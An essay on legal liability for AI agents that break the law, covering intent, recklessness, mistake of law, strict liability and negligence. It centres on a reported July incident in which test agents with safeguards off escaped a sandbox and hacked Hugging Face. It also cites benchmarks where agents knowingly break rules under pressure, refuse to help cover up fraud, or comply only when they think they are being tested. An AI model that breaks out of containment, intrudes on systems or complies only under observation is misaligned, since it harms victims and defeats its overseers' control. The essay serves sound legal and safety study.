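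Combining what several employees knew works less well for proving intent than for proving knowledge. An article on Mondaq, a legal-news site, cites a 2009 decision against the tobacco company Philip Morris for the rule that corporate criminal liability "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees". If three employees each had an innocent piece of information, a prosecutor can't combine those pieces to prove a plan to break in.

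Wilful blindness applies to people who avoid finding out. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court said that such a person must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The Mondaq article describes a hypothetical struggling hospital that tells an agent to maximise receipts without breaking the law. After some months, the agent starts assigning false billing codes. Nobody at the hospital knowingly commits fraud. But if the finance director sees receipts jump while patient numbers stay flat, suspects the codes are false and cancels the audit, a jury could treat the director as knowing about the fraud.

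The July facts look different from deliberate avoidance. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert, and staff investigated but came to the wrong conclusion about whether to stop the run. The doctrine also does not cover a company that never collects enough information to become suspicious. Just Security notes that the unpredictability of generative AI arguably shields developers wherever the law requires knowledge or wilfulness. If so, a developer that studies its agents closely may be easier to convict than one that does not.

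### Recklessness in releasing or testing the agent

Recklessness fits an unpredictable agent much better, because the accused need only be aware of a risk. Cohen and colleagues rely on a provision of the hacking statute that punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage as a result. They argue that giving a capable model a hacking task, with its safeguards off and restricted internet access, could amount to reckless disregard of a known risk.

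Their argument has a serious gap. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* points out that even the provisions aimed at carelessness require intentional access, so showing recklessness about the damage is not enough.

The precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite do not close this gap, because the defendant in each case had chosen the access. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, a graduate student whose self-copying program had spread across the early internet and crashed machines. The court held that the government had to prove he intended the access, but not that he intended to cause damage. Morris had not meant to crash anything, but he had written the code to guess passwords and exploit security flaws, so he plainly meant it to get into other people's computers. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a car maker was sued over a software update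 that had unintentionally caused damage, but the company had chosen to send the update.

If the statute did punish recklessness about access, the case against OpenAI would be much stronger. Its staff had recent evidence that agents were escaping, and the tests resumed two days after the July takeover. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley called the failure to take more drastic action "reckless". A court would also have to consider the fixes made before the restart. If the people who approved the restart honestly thought the fixes had removed most of the risk, they may have been careless without being reckless.

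Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record the risk assessment, the containment measures and who approved any reduction in safeguards. They say this record can be an effective defence. It can also prove that the company was aware of the risk, which is half of what a prosecutor needs. The record will help the company if its precautions were proportionate to the recorded risk, but may do great harm to its defence if they were not.

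British lawyers have noticed a similar gap in the Computer Misuse Act 1990, whose basic offence requires the accused to know that the access is unauthorised. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* raises the possibility of making it an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real-world cyber harm. The mental element would then apply to the release, which humans still decide on, rather than to the break-in. In the US, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have proposed making developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities.

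### Reading intent from design and logs

Because an agent leaves far more evidence of its aims than its developer does, some scholars want courts to use evidence about the agent to assess the developer. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose using a system's pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its predictions as a proxy for foresight, and its safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care. A causal graph would then connect these features to the choices of developers, fine-tuners, deployers and users, without making the system itself a defendant.

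In one of the paper's examples, an agent receives a lawful request for a report on market trends and creates other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user never asked for copying, and the agents cannot be sued. Under the proposal, a court would examine how the system came to use copying as a means of producing the report and what its makers had done to prevent it.

Such an inquiry would produce plenty of evidence about the July intrusion. The missing safeguards are strong evidence about OpenAI because people decided to remove them, but the agents' pursuit of Hugging Face is much weaker evidence of what anyone at the company wanted. The framework is therefore more useful for proving recklessness or negligence than intent.

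It is also unclear how far a court can trust the logs. The Mondaq article cites the view that an AI's intent will be mostly opaque and that investigators may be unable to work out how it reached a decision. That view now seems too pessimistic for agents that write out their reasoning, as many of those in July did. But this reasoning may leave out part of what produced an action, and a prosecutor would need to show that it was reliable enough to help prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt.

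### Objective standards and fictional intent

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin argue that the law should largely replace tests of mental state with objective standards. If liability depends on intention, they argue, using AI might give people immunity for conduct that would make them liable if they did it themselves. The law could instead presume that actors intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions, require reasonable care, or impose strict liability. In each case, the duty would fall on the people and companies that design, deploy and use the system.

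Ayres and Balkin's main example is defamation. A public figure who sues for libel in the US must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The rule exists so that fear of being sued does not stop people from discussing public issues. A language model has no such fear, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give its output the same protection. They would ask whether the companies behind it took reasonable steps, such as installing filters, to reduce false statements.

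The argument is persuasive for civil claims but less so in criminal law, where the engineer or company on trial needs protection from punishment even though the agent does not. The presumption about foreseeable consequences also has a constitutional problem. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the Supreme Court overturned a murder conviction because the judge had told jurors that the law presumes a person intends the ordinary consequences of voluntary acts. Jurors may infer intent from the evidence, but the prosecution has to prove it. A legislature that wants objective standards for agents' crimes would have to write offences that do not require intent.

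*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) keeps the concept of intent but treats it as a legal tool that need not describe a mental state. Courts already hold people to contracts they privately meant as a joke, and statutes enforce contracts that software makes without human review. The decision to deploy the software supplies the necessary intent. The paper would let courts treat an agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, even if this is sometimes a fiction, and attribute that conduct to a human or corporate principal.

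In one experiment, an agent had to build a working web server with a login system while the researchers introduced missing software, permission errors and other faults. In fifty trials the agent never replaced its goal, even when it gave up. It rarely repeated a failed command and usually tried another approach. Courts often infer purpose from this kind of persistence in people. But the researchers set the agent's goal, so the result is little help to a court in deciding who intends a harmful step that nobody requested. It may be better evidence of risk, since a developer that knows its agents keep looking for ways around obstacles has reason to expect that some of those ways will be illegal.

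Gervais and Nay point out that criminal law already uses a fiction when it convicts companies, which have no minds. But courts normally start with an employee who really did intend the crime, and attribute that intent to the employer. In the July case, no employee had the intent. If OpenAI's decision to run the agents counted as intent, every operator would be treated as intending whatever its agents did, and the intent requirement would no longer distinguish a company that wanted a break-in from one that had tried to prevent it.

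## Deciding whether ignorance of the law excuses

A company whose agent has broken a rule usually can't defend itself by saying that nobody there knew the rule existed. Under the principle that lawyers call *ignorantia juris*, not knowing the law is no excuse for breaking it. Most offences that require knowledge require knowledge of the facts rather than of the law, so a mistake about the facts can defeat a charge.

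Suppose a company asks an agent to choose a photograph for its website, and the agent takes one that belongs to a stock library. If the agent thought the company had bought a licence, it made a mistake of fact. If it knew there was no licence but thought anyone may use a picture they find online, it made a mistake of law. *Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026), which tests agents' compliance with copyright law, found agents making the mistake of fact. Some reasoned that an image in the project folder must already have been cleared for use. Neither mistake would defeat an ordinary civil claim for infringement, which requires no fault. Either could defeat a criminal charge in the US, where only wilful infringement is a crime.

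Courts consider the mistake of the defendant, which is a company or a person rather than the agent. Nobody at OpenAI could plausibly claim not to know that breaking into another company's servers is illegal. OpenAI's better argument is that its staff did not know agents were inside Hugging Face's servers, which is a mistake of fact. Ignorance of the law is more likely to come up when agents run ordinary errands, such as advertising flats or recording calls, because these are subject to many rules that vary by place.

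### Why the law refuses the excuse

The oldest justification for not excusing ignorance of the law is that anyone can find out what the law is. This is fairly realistic for agents, though optimistic for people, few of whom read statutes. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) cites an early test in which GPT-4 applied legal rules to facts correctly 82.2% of the time, although language models recalled the rules correctly only 59.2% of the time. Newer models do much better, and an agent with a search tool doesn't need to rely on memory. An operator can use the same agent to look up the law, but the operator may also need to know more law than before, because an agent can do business in fifty states in an afternoon. The developer of a general-purpose agent can't list every bylaw the agent will encounter, but can teach it that fraud and hacking are illegal and give it a way to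 look up the rest.

Oliver Wendell Holmes, the American judge, gave a different reason in *The Common Law* (1881), that accepting the excuse would encourage people to stay ignorant. An agent gains nothing from ignorance unless its training rewards ignorance. But a developer saves money if it doesn't teach the agent the law or test whether the agent complies, and an operator saves money by buying the cheaper agent that results. If ignorance excused them, both would have a reason to stay ignorant.

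The English jurist John Austin worried that courts could seldom tell whether someone was really ignorant of the law. Holmes objected that a court could make the accused prove it. This is even less of a problem with agents, because investigators can question the same model again and read the text it was working from. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a court could treat an agent as knowing any information someone gave it while it was working, and perhaps anything its training data often repeated. It is still hard to prove what an operator's managers knew, so for companies, Holmes's argument about incentives seems the best reason to keep the rule.

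### Where ignorance does excuse

One exception comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lambert v. California* (1957). Los Angeles required anyone with a felony conviction who stayed in the city for more than five days to register with the police. Lambert had a forgery conviction and had lived there for more than seven years without registering. The trial court refused to hear evidence that she didn't know about the duty, and imposed a $250 fine and three years' probation. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because Lambert had done nothing except live in the city, which wouldn't prompt a person to ask whether they had to register. Justice Felix Frankfurter, dissenting, predicted that the decision would remain an isolated one, and courts have applied it narrowly. The exception will seldom help a company whose agent broke the law by taking an action rather than by failing to take one.

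Some statutes make knowledge of illegality part of the offence. In *Liparota v. United States* (1985), a restaurant owner had bought food stamps from an undercover agent for less than their face value. The statute punished anyone who "knowingly" acquired them in an unauthorised way. The Court required proof that the owner knew the purchase was unauthorised, partly because the statute might otherwise make criminals of people who did not know they were doing anything wrong.

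*Cheek v. United States* (1991) held that an honest misunderstanding of tax law, even an unreasonable one, is a defence to tax crimes that require a person to act "willfully". John Cheek, an airline pilot, had stopped filing tax returns after attending meetings of a group that taught that wages were not income. That belief was a defence if he honestly held it, but his belief that the tax laws were unconstitutional was not, because it showed that he knew what they required.

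Reliance on official advice can also excuse a defendant. In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), a state commission told witnesses that they could refuse to answer its questions, and the state then prosecuted them for refusing. The Supreme Court overturned most of the convictions. The Model Penal Code has a similar defence for people who reasonably rely on an official statement of the law that turns out to be wrong.

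*United States v. International Minerals* (1971) limits how far a company can rely on *Liparota*. The company had shipped corrosive acids without describing them properly on the shipping papers, and the statute punished anyone who "knowingly" violated the shipping regulations. The Court held that the government did not have to prove the company knew about the regulations. Dangerous materials are so likely to be regulated that anyone who knows they are handling such materials is presumed to know there are rules. A shipper who honestly thought the acid was distilled water would still have a defence, because that is a mistake of fact. The Court suggested that it might treat rules about pencils or paper clips differently.

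*Lambert* and *International Minerals* both depend on whether the circumstances gave the defendant a reason to ask about the law. Running an agent that can break into computers, with its safeguards off, is more like shipping acid than shipping paper clips. Running an agent that only arranges meetings is more like shipping paper clips, at least until the agent starts buying corporate sponsorships.

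### Four cases

Suppose a landlord asks an agent to find quiet tenants, and the agent advertises the flat as unsuitable for children. US housing law forbids such advertisements, and the agent's training covered the rule. The landlord can't plead ignorance and is probably liable. It is less clear whether a court should treat the landlord as knowing the rule because the agent's training covered it. The law usually treats an employer as knowing what its employees know about their work, but if the agent is only a tool, it has no knowledge to attribute to the landlord. This would matter under a statute like the one in *Cheek*, where the accused is guilty only if they knew the law. The agent's training is more useful as evidence against the developer, since it suggests that the developer taught the agent the rule without checking that it would follow it.

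A rule may also be too local or too new to appear in the agent's training data. Suppose a city begins requiring a licence number in every advertisement for a holiday flat two months after that data ends. An owner whose agent omits the number is like one who hasn't read the local news. The Model Penal Code offers a defence only if the authorities had not published the law or otherwise made it reasonably available. *Lambert* is little help either, because people who let flats for money have good reason to ask about licences. The developer didn't publish the advertisement, so a claim against it would probably require proof that it was careless, perhaps in giving the agent no way to look up new rules.

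In the next case, a shop owner asks an agent whether the shop may record customers' calls without telling them. The agent says yes, but California generally requires everyone's consent to record a confidential call. The defence of official advice fails because neither the agent nor its developer is a public official. American courts usually reject even a lawyer's advice as an excuse, partly because defendants could look for a lawyer who would tell them what they wanted to hear. A Delaware court made an exception in *Long v. State* (1949), where a man accused of bigamy had consulted a lawyer about his divorce before remarrying. The court thought such a diligent effort to obey the law could excuse him.

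Extending *Long* to agents would be risky, because an owner could easily rephrase the question until the agent said yes and then delete the earlier answers. Under a statute that requires knowledge of illegality, though, the owner's honest belief matters, however poor its source. A confident answer to one careful question would be good evidence that the belief was honest, whereas asking five times and getting four warnings would be good evidence that it wasn't.

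A developer might release an agent to gather contact details for sales teams without checking which privacy rules apply. Under the ordinary rule, its ignorance is no excuse. But if the offence requires knowledge of illegality, a developer that never thought about the law may be safer than one that asked its lawyers and was warned of a problem. Wilful blindness doesn't fully solve this, because it applies only to those who already suspect the truth. The presumption in *International Minerals* would help if courts extended it to fields that everyone knows are regulated. For data-protection fines, the EU's Court of Justice asks whether the company could have been unaware that its conduct was an infringement, whether or not it knew the rule. That seems the better test for developers, since it gives them no reason to avoid legal advice.

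### Building agents to obey the law

If an agent can read the law, its developer might be able to make it follow the law. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that agents in high-stakes settings, especially in government, should refuse to take illegal actions even when their users want them to. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would harm their users too much. Under the proposal, the law would impose duties directly on agents without giving them rights, and developers and users would remain accountable. O'Keefe and colleagues compare this to requiring a knife that could perceive an imminent murder to retract its blade.

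The proposal gives priority to the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and to basic tort law, rather than demanding perfect obedience to every law, and it might let an agent take some legal risks. Where the law is unclear, an agent could predict how a court would rule, but it could not base that prediction on bribing the judge or hiding evidence. Governments could enforce the duty through fines and damages, or require proof that an agent follows the law before anyone deploys it. They could also let people cancel contracts that a henchman induced them to sign.

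*Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) records several criticisms of law-following AI, which more than forty scholars discussed in Cambridge in August 2025. People often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as speed limits, and some rules are tolerable only because nobody enforces them strictly. Someone would also have to decide whether agents should follow a law's text or its purpose. An agent might also discriminate unlawfully in deciding whom to refuse. For example, if it had learned that men commit more violent crime, it might refuse a man's request but grant the same request from a woman.

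Participants also disagreed about whether the proposal is necessary for private companies. Some thought employer-style liability would give these companies enough reason to control their agents. Others doubted it, because insurers will pay many of the claims and cyber-insurance does not seem to have improved security much.

The objection about perfect enforcement is much weaker for computer intrusion than for minor rules, since few people want any hacking to be tolerated. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) raises a harder problem: conduct that is harmless from one person may be damaging when agents do it very fast or in large numbers. An agent could obey every existing law and still do harm that legislators never needed to forbid.

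### Whether agents follow rules they know

Better legal knowledge would have done little to prevent the July intrusion, since agents joined the attack even though they recognised it as unethical. Recent tests suggest that such behaviour is common. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 openly available models on 97 office tasks that an agent could finish only by breaking a rule, for example by paying a claim on hold for a fraud review. The rule appeared either in an internal document or in the user's instructions. In some runs, the software also told the agent to finish the job and sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped.

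When agents under this pressure broke a rule from a document, they had already displayed the rule in 98.3% of cases. In 87 of a sample of 98 such violations, the agent had written the rule down before acting. These were workplace rules, not statutes, and results differed widely by model. Under pressure, GLM 5.3 broke 1.0% of the document rules and gpt-oss-120b broke 89.7%. An operator's choice of model may therefore affect compliance more than how much law the model knows.

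In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had agents buy toner under a state environmental regulation. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, while an uncertified one charged $2,800. Across different wordings and fines, the 12 models complied between 43.5% and 89.5% of the time. In about 96% of the violations, the agent's reasoning mentioned the regulation. Naming a small, unlikely fine often reduced compliance, apparently because agents treated the fine as a price. When the prompt also described the regulation without commanding compliance and the user cited a deadline, no model complied more than 9% of the time. A general instruction to obey all laws restored full compliance in only one model.

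Ignorance played a larger part in *Copyright-Bench*. Hui and colleagues gave 11 models a choice of similar images, always including a lawful one that would do the job. When copyright wasn't mentioned, the models chose a protected image in about 38% to 50% of runs, and human participants did so about 36% of the time. In about 45 of 100 sampled violations, the agent had never opened the file information that contained the copyright notice. A reminder to respect copyright cut the models' rate to between 10% and 25%, but people given the same reminder almost stopped choosing protected images.

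Telling an agent what the law says may not make it more likely to comply. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gave seven older models innocent requests that they could carry out lawfully or unlawfully under EU law. The models acted lawfully 38% to 55% of the time. Adding the relevant legislation and an order to comply to one model's instructions made a negligible difference.

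| Test and model | What the researchers changed | Violations before | Violations after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, average of 12 models | Pressed the agent to finish, with the rule in a document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| Lee and colleagues, average of 12 models | Moved the rule from a document to the user's instructions, with the same pressure | 43.6% | 8.5% |
| Hui and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Opus choosing a website image | Told the agent to respect copyright | 38.3% | 10.8% |
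| Okamoto and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash under a rule worded as a command | Mentioned a small, unlikely fine | 0% | 66% |
| Lichkovski and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Added the text of the law and an order to comply | About 45% | Little change |

Some models refuse when the crime is obvious. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a fictional chief executive told agents to help cover up fraud and violence. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2 refused in all ten runs, while DeepSeek v3.2 refused only once.

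The easiest step for an operator is to state important rules in the instructions instead of leaving them in a manual. Developers have a harder task, because an agent may learn to comply only when it thinks someone is testing it. *Norms at a Price* (2026) argues that training on scored behaviour tends to select for this. The paper recommends making the worst violations technically impossible and reserving training and human oversight for rules that require judgement. However, the July agents got out of OpenAI's sandbox, which was supposed to make outside attacks impossible.

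## Deciding whether the offence requires fault at all

Some offences don't require a guilty mind, so a prosecutor can win a conviction without proving what anyone at the company intended or knew. Selling adulterated food, polluting a river and speeding are such offences in many countries. The main American and British hacking offences do require a guilty mind, which is why the July intrusion is so hard to prosecute. A legislature could write a new offence for break-ins by agents, but it would have to decide whether a company that had taken care should still be guilty.

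### How courts recognise these offences

In the mid-nineteenth century, British judges began convicting people of some crimes, which lawyers call public welfare offences, without proof of a guilty mind. In *R v Woodrow* (1846), a dealer was guilty of possessing adulterated tobacco although he did not know it was adulterated. The Supreme Court of Canada, in *R. v. Sault Ste. Marie (City)* (1978), later described this form of liability as a judicial creation "founded on expediency", because it spared prosecutors from proving a state of mind in petty cases.

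The U.S. Supreme Court accepted strict liability in *United States v. Balint* (1922). The defendants had sold opium and coca products without the official order form, and the indictment did not allege that they knew what the products were. The Court held that the indictment didn't have to allege this, even though the offence carried a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The Court thought Congress had preferred to risk punishing an innocent seller than to risk exposing innocent buyers to dangerous drugs.

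Later decisions limited strict liability. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), a scrap dealer collected spent bomb casings from an Air Force range and sold them for $84. He said he thought the Air Force had abandoned them, but the trial judge refused to let the jury consider this. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because theft had required intent for centuries, and Congress had not abolished that requirement just by leaving it out of a statute. The Court contrasted theft with public welfare offences, which usually carry small penalties and do little damage to a person's reputation.

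*Staples v. United States* (1994) concerned a man whose rifle could fire automatically, so he had to register it. He said it had never fired that way for him. The Court required proof that he knew it could, partly because many Americans lawfully own guns and partly because the offence carried up to ten years in prison. A severe penalty suggests that Congress wanted proof of a guilty mind, unless the statute clearly provides otherwise.

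These cases give some idea of how an American court would read a new statute that did not mention a mental state but punished running an agent that enters a computer without permission. The court would probably require knowledge if the penalty were years in prison, especially since breaking into a computer resembles older crimes such as burglary. It would be more likely to treat the crime as a public welfare offence if the penalty were a modest fine on companies that test hacking agents.

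### What the responsible-officer doctrine would mean for AI executives

Under the American responsible-officer doctrine, a manager can be guilty of a public welfare offence that someone else in the company committed. The doctrine began with *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), in which a drug wholesaler shipped mislabelled and adulterated drugs. The jury convicted the company's president but not the company. The Supreme Court voted five to four to uphold the conviction because he stood "in responsible relation to a public danger". The dissenters objected that guilt is personal and that the president was not aware of any wrongdoing.

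In *United States v. Park* (1975), the US Supreme Court explained what the prosecution has to prove. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rodents in its Philadelphia warehouse in 1970 and in its Baltimore warehouse the next year. The Food and Drug Administration wrote to Park, who left the problem to subordinates he trusted, and inspectors found signs of rodents in Baltimore again in March 1972. Park was convicted and fined $250. The Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation and had failed to do so. An officer who was powerless to prevent the violation would have a defence.

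An offence that doesn't require proof of knowledge can still lead to jail. In *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), an appeals court upheld three-month jail sentences for two egg-company executives after a salmonella outbreak. They had pleaded guilty without admitting that they knew the eggs were contaminated.

The doctrine can't fill the gap in the hacking statute, because it applies only where the underlying offence requires no guilty mind. If Congress created such an offence for intrusions by agents, prosecutors would look for the people with authority over OpenAI's hacking tests. The facts would closely resemble those in *Park*, since OpenAI, like Acme, knew of a problem and tried to fix it, but the problem came back. OpenAI's explanation that its leaders had not yet seen the significance of some warnings would be a poor defence, because the test depends on authority rather than knowledge.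 An executive who can cancel a test would also find it hard to claim powerlessness, but might argue that no precaution could have stopped a new kind of escape.

### The Canadian middle category

In 1970, the city of Sault Ste. Marie, Ontario, hired a company to dispose of its refuse. The company covered some springs beside a creek and piled the refuse on top until the heap came within twenty feet of the water. After a court convicted the company of polluting the creek, Ontario also prosecuted the city. Different lower courts acquitted the city, convicted it, threw out the charge and ordered a new trial.

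One objection to convicting the city without proof of fault is that punishing the blameless is unjust. Defenders of absolute liability reply that these offences are regulatory, usually with slight penalties and little stigma. They argue that people will take more care if they know that no excuse will help them, and that proving fault in every minor case would overwhelm the courts.

Justice Brian Dickson, writing for the Supreme Court of Canada, found the objection more persuasive. There was no evidence that absolute liability made people more careful, and somebody taking every reasonable precaution might see little point in taking more. A convicted person still lost time, legal fees and some reputation. Penalties had also grown from $20 or $25 to thousands of dollars, with possible imprisonment for a second conviction in the city's case. Courts already heard evidence of care at sentencing,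 so they could also hear it when deciding guilt.

The regulatory reply is stronger for AI companies than it was for a Victorian tobacco dealer, because a company can't go to prison and a modest fine for an agent's violation can be seen as a cost of running a risky business. But the reply weakens as fines grow, and it does not justify jailing an executive who did everything that could reasonably be expected.

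Dickson rejected the choice between full mens rea and absolute liability, and recognised three categories of offence:

| Category | What the prosecution must prove | What the accused can do |
|---|---|---|
| Full mens rea | The act and a mental state such as intent, knowledge or recklessness | Raise a reasonable doubt about either |
| Strict liability | The act | Prove that it took all reasonable care, or reasonably believed in facts that would have made the act innocent |
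| Absolute liability | The act | Dispute the act, but not rely on having taken care |

Public welfare offences are normally strict liability offences. Words such as "knowingly" or "wilfully" make an offence one of full mens rea, while absolute liability applies only if the legislature has clearly chosen it. Under strict liability, the prosecution must prove the act beyond reasonable doubt, but the accused has a defence if it shows that it probably took reasonable care. The Court put this burden on the accused because it usually has the evidence, especially if it is "a large and complex corporation".

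In *Re B.C. Motor Vehicle Act* (1985), the Supreme Court of Canada later held that the constitution forbids combining absolute liability with possible imprisonment. In *R v Wholesale Travel* (1991), it allowed legislatures to keep the burden of proving due diligence on the accused.

### What OpenAI would have to prove

Under a strict-liability offence of this kind, the prosecution would only have to prove that OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems without permission. OpenAI would then have to show that it had what the Court called a "proper system" to prevent the offence and had taken reasonable steps to keep it working.

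OpenAI could point to its sandbox, its monitoring tool and the staff on call. To show that these made up a proper system, it would need records of how engineers had tried to break out of the sandbox before they switched off the models' safeguards. It would also need to show who could stop a run and which alerts required them to do so.

It would be harder to show that OpenAI had kept the system working. OpenAI would have to explain what it changed after each earlier warning, and how it tested the July fixes before it restarted the tests. Staff's belief that the fixes had closed every route out would help only if it was reasonable. The next escape does not prove the belief unreasonable, but a court would want more evidence than the engineers' confidence.

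Under Canadian law, a company's due diligence defence depends on whether the people who direct it were diligent. A mistake by on-call staff would not automatically defeat the defence, because senior managers could have set up a good system that the staff failed to follow. But if reports of escaping agents did not reach anyone senior enough to recognise the danger, the system itself looks inadequate.

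Hiring a contractor does not by itself decide liability either. The Court asked whether the accused could and should have controlled the activity at the point where the pollution occurred. It thought that householders would not be responsible if their rubbish collector tipped the load into a river, but that a large corporation giving industrial waste to an inexperienced local firm would probably be in a different position. A customer who asks a booking agent for a place in a spin class is much like the householder. Anthropic had more control over its hacking tests, so it would have to show what it did to check that the environment supplied by Irregular was offline.

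### Fault without knowledge in *Deutsche Wohnen*

European data-protection law also falls between full mens rea and absolute liability, but it requires the regulator to establish fault. The main authority is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Deutsche Wohnen SE v Staatsanwaltschaft Berlin* (2023). Deutsche Wohnen, a German property company, kept tenants' identity documents and financial records in an electronic archive. In 2017 an inspector found no assurance that the company needed the data or would erase it. The regulator later fined the company about €14.4 million for failing to take the necessary measures between May 2018 and March 2019.

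A Berlin court closed the case because German law required an offence by an identifiable person in a senior position. The EU court rejected that requirement and held that a company can be liable for infringements by anyone acting on its behalf in the course of its business, even if no manager took part in them or knew about them.

Several governments argued that EU countries could go further and impose fines without fault. The court disagreed and held that a fine requires an intentional or negligent infringement, partly because the data-protection regulation tells authorities to consider intent and negligence. But a company that did not know it was breaking the regulation can still be fined if it "could not be unaware" that its conduct was an infringement.

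The case would be slightly different if an AI agent copied tenants' bank statements into the wrong database. The software is not a person acting for the company, but the company could not blame the agent, because the company is responsible for the data processing. It would be harder to decide whether the company was negligent. An inspector had warned Deutsche Wohnen, while a company surprised by its agent's first mistake might have a good argument that it was not at fault.

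### How enacted AI statutes treat fault

The EU's AI Act (2024) requires fault for some fines. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, only for an intentional or negligent infringement. For other companies, the Act lists intent and negligence among the factors that affect a fine, but does not expressly require either. Under the reasoning in *Deutsche Wohnen*, these fines might require fault too. However, the AI Act leaves much of the detail of these penalties to member states, whereas the data-protection regulation gave them no discretion over fault.

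The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* requires intent for its main prohibitions. For example, nobody may develop or deploy a system that "intentionally aims" to encourage a person to commit a crime. This rule does not seem to cover an agent that commits the crime itself without encouraging anyone, even if its developer wanted the crime. Discriminatory results alone do not prove intent to discriminate. The Act also presumes that defendants used reasonable care and gives them 60 days to cure a violation. It protects defendants who discover their own violations through testing, which removes one reason to avoid testing.

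Colorado has abandoned the reasonable-care duty for which its AI law was best known. The Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado 2024 SB205 Enrolled* (2024) would have required developers to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the state scrapped the law before it could take effect on 30 June 2026.

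Its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), mainly requires companies to keep records and tell people when software influences important decisions about them, such as hiring or lending decisions. A company can breach these duties without intent or carelessness, although it usually gets 60 days to fix the breach. The attorney general may skip that period if the violation was knowing or repeated. In discrimination cases under existing law, courts must divide fault between developer and deployer, and using the software is no defence. A legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay the new law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

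California's SB 53 applies to developers of the most powerful models. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They can be penalised for failing to do so even without intent or negligence. PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* explains that the law makes an exception for false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. This exception resembles a due-diligence defence but covers only a developer's statements.

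| Law | Fault required for a penalty | Maximum penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Intent or negligence | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Commission can impose fines since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, other companies | Not expressly required, but relevant to the fine | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, usually whichever is higher | Penalty rules apply since August 2025, though some duties start later |
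| Texas | Intent for the main prohibitions | $200,000 for a violation that can't be cured; up to $40,000 a day if it continues | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Colorado | None stated for the disclosure duties | $20,000 per violation | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 53 | None stated for failing to publish or follow a plan | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |

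None of the three state laws would have done much about the July intrusion. Texas's law would require intent, and Colorado's concerns decisions about people. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California's SB 53 did not cover the intrusion either, which Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, called a mistake. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after the intrusion.

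OpenAI may still be liable under SB 53 for a less dramatic failure. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the company had released new models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). If OpenAI's published plan required those assessments, California's attorney general would not need to prove that anyone meant to break the promise. But holding developers strictly to their own plans also gives them a reason to promise less.

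## Testing for negligence

If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence, it would have to prove that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, that OpenAI breached this duty by taking too little care, that the breach caused the break-in, and that the break-in caused a loss for which a court can award damages. It would not need to prove intent or knowledge.

Developers and operators face the same test, but the evidence against them differs. Suppose the booking assistant runs on another company's model and damages the gym's system.

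| What the gym must prove | Claim against the model's developer | Claim against the booking company |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Damage to strangers' systems was a foreseeable result of releasing the model | Damage to gyms' systems was a foreseeable result of running the assistant |
| Breach | Careless training, testing or warnings | Careless choice of model, permissions or supervision |
| Causation | Better training or a clearer warning would probably have prevented the damage | Tighter permissions or a human check would probably have prevented the damage |
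| Loss | The cost of repairing the system | The same cost, which the gym can recover only once |

### How much care is enough

The best-known test for negligence comes from Learned Hand, an American federal judge. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident without it (P) multiplied by the loss the accident would cause (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L.

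Anthropic found three break-ins in 141,006 test runs, which gives a rough value for P of one in 47,000. Suppose, for illustration, that a break-in costs its victim $500,000. Then P × L is about $10.64 per run, and a developer that could prevent the break-ins by spending $5 per run on monitoring would be negligent not to. If the monitoring would stop only a third of them, it would save about $3.55 per run, which is less than it costs, so under the formula the developer would not be negligent for going without it.

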